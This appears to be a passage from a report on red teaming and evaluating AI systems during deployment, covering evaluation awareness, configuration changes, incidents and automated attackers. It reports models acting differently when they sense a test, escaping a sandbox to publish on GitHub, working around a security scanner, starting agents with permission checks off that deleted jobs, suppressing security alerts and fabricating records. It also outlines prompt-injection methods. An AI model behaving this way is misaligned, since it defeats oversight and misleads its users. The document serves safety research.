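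In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) reports that some of the training had the side effect of at least doubling evaluation awareness. A trained model might therefore do better because it had become more honest or because it recognised the tests more often. Hobbhahn also reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when the researchers removed awareness and less common when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that the ordinary test results made the models look somewhat better than they were.

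Models don't always behave better as they become more aware of being tested. Over the course of its capabilities training, o3 mentioned testing much more often, but its rate of misaligned actions rose and fell with no significant overall change.

By 2026, models' awareness of being tested was affecting safety reviews. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This seems to have been Apollo's review of Claude Opus 4.6, since Longterm Wiki says Apollo found that model's awareness too strong to assess it properly. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Mythos later behaved as if it had recognised a test, though its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

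OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra states that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed similarly on most alignment tests. This comparison doesn't show how often either model recognises a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that developers are falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He is right if awareness raises scores, but OpenAI's comparison with real use gives some reason to doubt that it always does.

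*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from the same month, in which two Claude models were put in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still exploited accidental flaws in a public programming task. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, but if the results hold up, a company that relied on obvious traps would think Fable 5.2 more honest than it is.

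### When awareness makes a model look worse

A model that is trying to pass a test may still behave badly, because it may misjudge what earns a good grade or have learned that graders reward cheating. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an extreme case from August 2026. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It did help when a grader was clearly visible and the prompt said that its work would be graded.

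Nobody would release that model, but OpenAI found a milder version of the problem in models it had deployed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in real work. In the test, an agent on a long task comes across something like a warning or a restriction and must decide how to respond. The researchers looked for comparable moments in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

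All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Worse performance in the test is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they knew someone was checking.

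The most likely explanation is that many models misunderstood the test. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions. A warning in a file can look a lot like an instruction planted by an attacker, so a model that ignored the warning may have been trying to pass.

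These figures alone can't establish the cause, because a confusing scenario might lead to both a wrong guess and a bad decision. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Naming the correct objective and naming a wrong one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions, while stating only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. In most test runs, the models' outputs already identified the scenario as an evaluation, which makes the second result less surprising. The result doesn't rule out an effect of awareness on a model that had taken the scenario to be real.

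It also needn't conflict with the result for Fable 5.2. The line added to that model's prompt described the benchmark as a measure of agent behaviour, which hints at what the grader is looking for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar distinction in Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries.

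### What a test score can still tell a company

*How we measure alignment* reports that models scoring better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI thinks the test remains useful for comparing models. The company uses fixed test suites like this one to track known problems across versions, including agents that get around restrictions and models that hide obstacles from users.

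That seems reasonable for large differences. But the gap between test and real use varied by about 27 points among only six models, so two models ten points apart in the test could rank in the opposite order in real use. The test's overall success rate of 46.1% is also not an estimate of how often Codex respects its users' warnings.

The comparison with real use also has weaknesses. Infobae notes that the researchers could only approximately match test cases with real ones. Real records may also make a model look better than it is, because failures that nobody recognises in them can be counted as acceptable behaviour.

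Some gaps between a model's behaviour in tests and in use have nothing to do with awareness. OpenAI says that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in cybersecurity evaluations fell more than 100-fold when it gave them ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions, according to IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026). A company that tested the bare model and compared it with the finished product in use might blame awareness for a difference caused by the software and instructions. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* similarly argues that a test can mislead even if it convinces the model that it is real, because it may not resemble the job the model will do.

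### Making scenarios more realistic

The most direct remedy is to give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Testers can start with a copy of a real project, use the tools that staff use, and choose a task that someone would plausibly assign. They can then read the transcripts in which the model recognised the test and change whatever gave it away. They should also record what the model thought the test was for, to avoid OpenAI's problem with warnings.

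This work has to continue for as long as models keep improving. Some tests can also only be made so natural, because a test of serious misconduct has to offer an opportunity for it. If such opportunities are rare in real work, including one will make even a perfect copy of an office look suspicious.

Developers can also try to make models less aware that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists two ways: limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing awareness during the test. Suppression helps developers check whether a result depends on awareness, but it could mislead them if they treat every thought about testing as the same, because models respond very differently depending on what they think the test is for. Training a model not to write about tests is riskier. OpenAI warns that this could make the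 model better at avoiding detection, so the company would see fewer signs of awareness without knowing whether awareness had fallen.

### Building tests from real conversations

Another approach is to use real conversations instead of invented scenarios. In December 2025 OpenAI described production evaluations, which start from conversations that users have had with an older model. The company removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and grades that reply. Because real people wrote the requests for real purposes, the model has far fewer clues that it is being tested.

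AI Productivity reports that models were significantly less likely to detect these tests than traditional ones. The method can also find problems nobody had thought to test for. Longterm Wiki says it revealed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which came from a bug in the model's training.

OpenAI has since used the method to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* argues that ordinary test suites may be too narrow for this and miss many of the uses that bring out bad behaviour. The researchers still consider traditional tests crucial for finding rare failures. If a serious failure occurs once in a million conversations, a replay of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

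Agents are harder to test this way than chatbots. A chatbot only has to write a reply, but an agent may open a file or run a command, and someone has to simulate the result. OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that inconsistencies in these simulated results can reveal the test even when the conversation is real. Old records also can't show how people will use an ability that the older model lacked.

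Privacy limits which records a company can use. For its simulations, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information, and analysed only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data. This is sensible, but it excludes users who refuse, and they may well include people doing the most sensitive work. Staff records also raise privacy concerns, because in a smaller group colleagues might recognise a person from the project alone. A company should tell its staff how it will use their sessions, and it shouldn't let managers use the tests to judge individual employees.

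### Comparing tests with behaviour in use

Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use. A company can do this only once people are using the model, which is too late to inform the first decision to deploy it. It can make the comparison during internal deployment, before the public gets access, as long as staff use the model for similar work and with similar settings.

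Real use can also reveal failures that a tester would probably not invent. In October 2026, a user told one of OpenAI's coding agents not to send Slack messages. IT-Online reports that the agent later applied the instruction to automated security alerts and had a second agent suppress them, even though the second agent had identified the action as unsafe. Companies can turn incidents like this into new tests.

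Models sometimes show evaluation awareness during real work too. In March 2026 OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's Codex conversations, while Hsu and Arnesen later found rates of 4.6% to 23.5%. The studies used different models and definitions, so the figures don't show a trend. The later study also looked specifically at moments when an agent met something like a warning, and such moments may resemble a test even when they are real. A company that wants to know whether its agents mistake real work for tests should therefore check those moments separately, because an average over all its records would hide them.

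## When the system changes after it was tested

A round of red teaming tests one configuration of a system: a particular model version, with its instructions, tools, permissions and memory, doing tasks of a certain length for a certain group of users. Few configurations last long. Six months into an internal deployment, the company may have replaced the model twice, allowed the system to start other agents and given contractors access to it. The results of the first round may no longer apply.

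### What a result depends on

The model version is the most obvious part of a configuration. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent works. A newer model often kept trying to get out. A company that had tested the sandbox only with the earlier models would have recorded no escapes, partly because those models stopped at its limits.

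Old instructions can cause trouble after the system around them changes. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of Anthropic's document, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Leftover instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record of what the agents did.

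New tools and permissions can turn a minor flaw into a serious one. Suppose the email assistant from the earlier example follows hidden instructions in 1% of attacks, and the company accepts this because the assistant can only write summaries. If the company later lets it send files, the attack success rate may still be 1%, but each success can now leak a document.

An assistant with memory can fail in ways that take more than one session to appear. If it saves a false instruction in its notes, it may act on it weeks later for a different user, whereas an assistant that starts afresh each day would have lost the instruction. Testers who reset the system before each attempt would never see this failure.

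A new group of users brings different requests and motives. A company may reasonably turn off a filter for a few biologists it knows well, but the same setting is much riskier for thousands of people someone else hired.

An agent is more likely to ignore a restriction at some point in a longer task, even if nothing else changes. If it has a 0.5% chance of doing so in each hour of work, it will do so in about one in 200 one-hour tests but in about 39% of 100-hour jobs. The true figure could be higher, since OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

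### A model built for long tasks

OpenAI learned this from a general-purpose model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. After OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that its existing tests had not caught.

One example came from an internal evaluation, not from staff use. The model being tested worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had instructions to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask for entries on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its entry there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries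 cite it.

The leak seems to have done little harm, but pausing staff access to the model could not have reversed it, because people outside OpenAI had already read the leaked material.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it worked around the scanner and said so openly. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence would not be. A control that approves or blocks one action at a time is therefore poorly suited to an agent that works for days.

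OpenAI paused internal use, built tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and made it easier for users to inspect what a session had done. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When it does, the user reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue.

That last step depends on a busy person's attention, so OpenAI has sensibly tuned the safeguards to interrupt people less than the deliberately cautious first version did. But each adjustment creates a new configuration, so the company has to check again that the monitor still catches what it caught before.

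### Replaying the incidents

Before restoring access, OpenAI reran the model with the new safeguards in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity.

In at least one case, that judgement is questionable. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to shut down on that machine, and only a timeout prevented this. In another case, it connected to other machines belonging to its user without a good reason, and tried but failed to reach machines belonging to other employees. Both failures look more serious if the company ranks them by the damage they could have done rather than the damage they did.

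OpenAI also warns that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices vary at random and the company can't reconstruct the environment perfectly. A replay without trouble may mean that the safeguard worked, or that the model never tried the bad action. If a model repeats its misbehaviour in 30% of replays, twenty replays would give the safeguard about six chances to act. Even if it caught all six, its true catch rate could be as low as about 61%. A company should therefore count only the replays in which the model tries the action. It should also run the same replays with the old safeguards, in a sealed copy, for comparison.

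As with any retest, developers also need variations and harmless cases. After the GitHub incident, for example, they could write tasks in which a user's instructions conflict with the rules of another website or document, and include a few where the user does want something published. OpenAI reports that when its models improved on tests built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in real use. It gives no figures, and it made several changes at once, so the other changes may explain some of the improvement.

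OpenAI argues that tests should match real work in length as well as content. A test of a three-day job can therefore take three days. Developers can save time by starting the test shortly before the point of failure, but then they won't learn how often the agent reaches that point by itself.

OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in this deployment by 20 July 2026, several weeks after it began restoring access. But this record is short and covers only limited use, and in the same month agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face.

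### A filter that one setting turned off

A single setting at Anthropic removed a safeguard from an entire group of users. The company runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first released models with them in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the company's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic says many of the vendors could not have screened out even people with basic technical skills who wanted biological weapons.

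The cause was a software flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filter would have blocked. Anyone watching the number of flagged conversations would have seen none from these platforms, just as if the filter had been working and the contractors had asked for nothing dangerous.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not raise real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

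This is fairly reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red teaming, which someone with bad intentions could have used as cover. Anthropic itself notes that such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Finding 30 of the 378 conversations harmless is consistent with as many as 34 harmful ones among the rest. The review also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, which the published counts don't show.

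In February 2026, while the filter was still off, Anthropic published its first risk report. It now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

Anthropic had tested these filters thoroughly, with invited testers, a public challenge and a bounty. These tests measured how well a working filter resists attack, so they could not reveal that the filter was off somewhere else. Someone could have found this with a much simpler test, by sending through every channel a harmless message that the filter was set to block, then checking that the message was blocked and logged.

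### Listing the configurations

A company can't retest a channel it has forgotten, so it needs an inventory of its configurations. Besides the details that define each configuration, the inventory should record which safeguards ought to be running, when someone last confirmed that they were, and how much of the traffic the monitors read. An invented example shows how a few of these columns can help:

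| Configuration | What it can do | Filter last confirmed | Sessions monitored | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant for all staff | Read shared documents | Yesterday | 25% | Three weeks ago |
| Coding agent for engineers | Change code and start other agents | Yesterday | 100% | Before the latest model version |
| Chat platform for contractors | Answer questions | Never | 0% | Never |

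The contractor platform needs attention today, even though it seems the least powerful of the three systems. The coding agent can do the most damage and needs a new round of red teaming soon.

The monitoring column matters because coverage can vary greatly within one company. According to rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors checks 25% of the important actions taken by the company's common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations all happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage. If a failure occurs in 100 sessions there, the monitor has only about an 18% chance of checking any of them.

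Red teamers should also try to reach models that they aren't supposed to have, because an inventory of intended access won't include access gained through a flaw. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

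In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to have AI models search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. Such records would help a company fill in and correct its inventory, but they only show what agents have done, and the inventory also has to cover what agents could do but haven't.

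There are soon too many combinations to test them all. Three model versions, four sets of tools, three levels of permission and two task lengths make 72. Twelve well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of choices, such as each set of tools with each level of permission. Those twelve could still miss a failure that requires three particular choices at once, so testers should add the combinations that staff use most and those that could do the most harm.

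### Changes that trigger a round

A company should test again when it changes any part of a configuration or any safeguard, without waiting for the next scheduled round. A full round for every small edit is impractical, so after a reworded instruction, testers might run the regression tests and make a few new attempts on the behaviour that the instruction governs. A change that lets the system spend money or start other agents should get a full round before anyone can use it. Small changes also accumulate, so the company could require a full round after every fifth minor edit, even if none seemed important.

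Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, as when a supplier updates a tool or a temporary exemption stays in place after its purpose has ended. Software can compare the live settings with the inventory every day and report any difference. Someone should also check that a filter is still on if it usually flags 40 conversations a week in one channel and then flags none for two weeks. Watching for such a drop wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the filter had never run and there was no earlier count to compare with.

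Incidents, including those at other companies, should also trigger a round of red teaming. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

### How often to test

Some flaws appear without a change that anyone notices, so the company also needs regular rounds. Suppose a flaw appears at a random time, rounds take place every $T$ days, and each round has an independent chance $p$ of finding the flaw. On average, the flaw is there for half an interval before the first round. Finding it takes an average of $1/p$ rounds, which adds $1/p-1$ full intervals after the first. The expected time to detection is therefore

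$$\frac{T}{2}+T\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)=T\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With a round every 30 days, this gives 45 days if the detection rate is 50% and 135 days if it is 20%.

Making each round better can shorten the delay in finding flaws as much as running rounds more often. A round every 90 days that finds 80% of flaws has an expected delay of 67.5 days, the same as a round every 15 days that finds 20%. Testing immediately after a change removes the wait for the first round, but with monthly rounds that find 20% of flaws, this cuts only 15 days from an expected delay of 135.

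These are averages, and some flaws last much longer. At a detection rate of 20% per round, about 11% of flaws survive ten rounds. If a configuration is outside the scope of every round, the detection rate for a flaw in it is zero, and the flaw stays until someone finds it by chance.

The more heavily people use a system, the less time a company can tolerate a flaw in it. Anthropic's contractors averaged roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, so a 45-day delay would have left about 18 million exchanges without the filter. A reliable daily automatic check would have reduced that to about 200,000. It makes sense to check settings like this daily and save the monthly rounds for flaws that require people to find them.

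### Why identical rounds do worse

The formula assumes that each round has a fresh chance of finding every flaw, which isn't true if the testers repeat the same tests. Suppose a fixed test suite can detect 20% of the flaws that might appear, and always detects those. If the company runs it monthly, it detects those flaws an average of 15 days after they appear, but it never detects the other 80%, however often the company runs it.

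Most testing falls between these extremes. Suppose each monthly round has a 38% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding any given hard one, and that the two are equally common. The average detection rate is still 20%, but the expected delay is 64 days for easy flaws and 1,485 for hard ones. The overall average is about 774 days, up from 135 in the original example. If the company changes its testers and methods between rounds, flaws that are hard to find in one round may be easy to find in the next, which brings the average delay back down.

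Repeating a test can reveal a failure that the first run missed by chance. When the configuration has changed, rerunning an old test also provides new information.

### Pausing and restoring access

A company should write down its conditions for pausing a system before it needs them, because by the time a problem appears, staff may depend on the model and have good reasons to keep it running. It would be reasonable to pause when an agent knowingly gets around a restriction, when a filter or its log has stopped working, or when a configuration with wide permissions has missed its scheduled round of red teaming. The pause can be partial. For example, if an agent starts other agents without permission checks, the company can withdraw that ability and leave the chat assistant running.

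OpenAI restored limited access before considering wider use. Staged access of this kind starts with a few people and narrow permissions, and the company extends either only after a set amount of use without serious trouble. If 20 people each run five sessions a day for 20 working days, they run 2,000 sessions in total. A failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions then has about an 86% chance of occurring at least once. If staff and monitors would notice each occurrence only half the time, the company has about a 63% chance of learning of the failure. At the same detection rate, it has about a 1% chance of learning of a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions.

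Staged access is therefore good for finding common failures but nearly useless for finding rare ones. It works best if the company adds people and permissions at different times, since otherwise the company won't know which change caused a new problem. Permissions for irreversible actions, such as publishing or deleting files, should come last.

### Triggers and intervals in company rules

The main published rules differ in how much they rely on events versus a calendar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles the most severe risks. It works alongside the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements. Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose revisions Anthropic (2026) explains in a public change log.

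| Document | What prompts an assessment | Regular work | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Deployment of a more capable model | Automated tests, with periodic deeper checks that the tests are still valid | Halt development at the "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Deployment, and possibly other points in the model's life | Monitoring after release | Don't deploy if the remaining risk is too high |
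| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | A new release, or a change in the risk from an individual model | A risk report every three to six months | Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems.

Rules based on a model's abilities can't catch every important change. The flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms didn't change what the models could do, so no ability threshold would have revealed it. The February risk report also missed it, because the platforms were outside its scope. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, cautions in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these reports still largely rely on what the company says about itself.

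The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a general trigger. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. This could work well if the conditions are precise enough for software to check, such as "no agent runs for more than 24 hours" or "every channel has a working filter". OpenAI also treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may later reveal greater abilities.

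Anthropic's reporting schedule leaves gaps. In February, the company said it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, in addition to the system card for each release. The next report appeared in August and covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

Testing more often can make the work worse. Anthropic's policy once required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, after finishing one set three days late, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Those evaluations measured what models could do rather than searching for flaws, but a red team also has to choose between frequent rounds and thorough ones. By the formula above, if a round every 90 days finds 30% of flaws, a round every 180 days has to find about 52%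 to detect them as quickly.

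## Using AI models as continuous testers

A company can test more often without exhausting its staff if AI models do much of the work. In automated red teaming, one model proposes a scenario, the system under test responds, and another model grades the response. The grades then guide the next attempt.

To test the email assistant, for example, the attacking model might write a message from a supposed colleague who wants a private file. If the assistant refuses, the attacker changes the story and tries again. If the assistant sends the file, the grader records a failure and the attacker looks for other messages that have the same effect. The test can run overnight, and someone reads the results in the morning.

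### How the attackers developed

Ethan Perez and colleagues, most at DeepMind, built an early AI tester, described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions for a chatbot, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies.

Getting a model to write many attacks has been easier than getting it to write varied ones. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

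Suppose an attacker model has one method that works half the time, while each untried method works 5% of the time. If it is rewarded only for success, it will keep using the first method, and 1,000 attempts will produce about 500 successes but reveal only one flaw. If it spends half its attempts on new methods, it will succeed only about 275 times, but about 25 of those successes will come from methods nobody had tried. The company learns more from the second approach, even though the attack success rate is nearly halved.

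OpenAI therefore changed the reward. One model listed goals, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, and OpenAI trained a separate attacker model to achieve them. The attacker earned a reward for succeeding and an extra reward if the attack differed from its earlier ones. The resulting attacks were more varied and still effective. The models involved are now old, but any company that trains an attacker still has to decide what counts as different. If new wording is enough, the attacker can earn the extra reward by rephrasing the same attack.

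In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red, which specialises in prompt injections, malicious instructions inserted into the text a model reads. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI started with a model that had not been trained to hack and had it play repeatedly against several other models in simulated settings, including web browsing, email and programming.

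GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and the defending models earn one when they resist the attack and complete their original task, as The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains. The defenders have to complete the task because an assistant could resist attacks by ignoring every email, but it would then be useless. Once the defenders learn to resist an attack, it no longer earns GPT-Red a reward, so GPT-Red has to find another.

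Through this loop, GPT-Red found a type of attack that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before. MIT Technology Review later heard from an unconnected team that had come up with something very similar around the same time. This overlap makes the discovery more useful to OpenAI, since it shows that the tool can find attacks that outsiders are also likely to find.

GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that need a conversation or use images. These are serious gaps, because some of the models Cisco tested were far more vulnerable in conversations than to single prompts, and Microsoft's testers once found a model much easier to attack through images than through text. A company that relied on GPT-Red alone could keep missing such flaws however long it ran the tool.

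An automated attacker must also be kept secure. OpenAI warned in 2024 that red teaming can produce information that helps people misuse models, and an automated attacker produces far more of this information than a person does. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic has published two of its automated testing tools. They mainly test for bad behaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving a user, whereas GPT-Red tests for ways an outsider could take control of the model.

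Anthropic's *Petri* describes a tool the company released in October 2025, in which an AI auditor acts out a researcher's scenario with the target model over many messages. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target tries to use. According to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Petri*, it can also change the target's standing instructions, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another route. A judge model then scores the transcript and summarises what the target did.

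Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent will admit to deleting the wrong folder. An auditor model can play a colleague, invent the folder and report that the deletion went wrong. If the agent admits the mistake, the auditor can go back a few messages and have the colleague mention that the last agent to make this mistake was switched off. The researcher gets back scores and transcripts, and should read at least the worst transcripts. Anthropic says that testing an idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work.

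Petri found behaviours such as deception and whistleblowing in its first tests, on 14 leading models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Launches Petri* reports that it found problems in all 14. This shows that the tool can provoke failures, but finding problems in every model isn't enough for a company to tell which one to worry about.

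Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make it harder for models to recognise a test. Version 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that this version separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

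Bloom measures one behaviour instead of exploring many. According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, a researcher describes the behaviour, one agent interprets the description, and another invents scenarios that might elicit the behaviour. Bloom then runs the scenarios, judges the results, and estimates how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is.

Anthropic wanted a faster way to create tests because they take a long time to write and can soon become obsolete. Tests may leak into the training data of new models, or the models may become too capable for them. Inventing new scenarios helps with both problems but makes comparison harder, since two versions of a model might get different scores only because they were tested on different scenarios. A company should therefore keep one set of scenarios for comparing versions and generate new ones to look for flaws.

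Anthropic published Bloom results for 16 models and four behaviours. Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists the behaviours as delusional sycophancy, instructed sabotage during a long task, self-preservation, and bias in the model's own favour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that the tool's scores correlated strongly with labels they assigned by hand, and that it reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

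Those are good signs, but a strong correlation shows only that Bloom's scores tend to rise and fall with people's. If a judge scored every transcript two points too high, its scores would correlate perfectly with people's, but it would still report far too many failures. A company should check Bloom's failure rate against human grades before using it to decide whether staff may use a model.

### How OpenAI uses auditing agents

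OpenAI describes AI auditors as one of its three ways to measure alignment, along with fixed tests and observation of models in training and use. It gives the auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures, according to Infobae. The auditors found models that used someone else's credentials to complete a task, removed validation checks that were delaying them, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user.

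Staff could easily miss failures like these in everyday use because the job appears to be done. Someone who asks for a table of results and gets one has little reason to suspect that the model made up three of the rows, but an auditor can check for made-up rows.

The auditors can't show how often models do these things in real use, as HeadTopics points out in *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*. An auditor may produce the same transcript of a fabricated record whether it needed five attempts or 50,000. A company should therefore record the number of attempts, then search its records of real use for the same behaviour.

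OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company also uses its strongest models to continuously red-team its research environment, where its models work. Using the strongest models is sensible, since a sandbox that contained last year's agents may not contain this year's. To judge how much this testing helps, we would need to know how many weaknesses the models find and how soon staff repair them. The testing is also risky, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

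### What automation does for a long deployment

An AI tester doesn't get bored, so it can put as much effort into the thousandth run as into the first, even if every earlier run found nothing. It can also start within minutes of a change to the system, at any hour.

Frequent testing can make up for a fairly low detection rate. By the formula for expected delay, monthly rounds that each find 50% of flaws take 45 days on average to detect a new one, while daily automated runs that each find 5% take 19.5 days. But as with identical monthly rounds, most of that gain disappears if the tool repeats the same attacks every day.

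Frequent testing also spreads the cost of building an automated attacker over more rounds. Suppose a company spends $2 million to train one, after which each automated round costs $1,000, compared with $15,000 for a human round. The savings would cover the training cost after about 143 rounds, which would take 12 years at one round a month but only 11 months at three a week. These invented figures leave out retraining, but they show why a company that tests after every change has more reason to automate than one that tests only before a release.

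### People compared with machines

In a 2026 comparison, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the target was GPT-5.1, in a copy of an arena from a 2025 study, and that GPT-Red had not trained on the scenarios.

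The result is impressive, but the two sides don't seem to have had equal resources. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training jobs, and its researchers worked on the tool for more than a year. The human results came from the earlier experiment.

The number of attempts could matter even more than the cost of training. Suppose every attempt, by a person or a machine, has an independent 2% chance of success. A tester who makes seven attempts at each scenario will succeed in about 13% of scenarios, and one who makes 91 will succeed in about 84%. Persistence could therefore explain the whole gap, even if both testers were equally skilled. Persistence is still valuable to a company that can afford it, but a higher success rate alone is not evidence that the machine had better ideas.

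Nasr and colleagues reported a 2025 contest in which people beat an automated search. That search was a weaker attacker than GPT-Red, and the contest pooled a large crowd's attempts, so the two results needn't conflict. A crowd's score depends heavily on whether one member's success is enough for a case to count.

No published comparison from 2026 seems to have given people and machines equal budgets. A fair comparison would give both sides the same total budget, include a share of the tool's training cost, and count distinct flaws instead of successful attempts. Counting successful attempts would rank a machine that exploited one flaw 400 times above a person who found six flaws.

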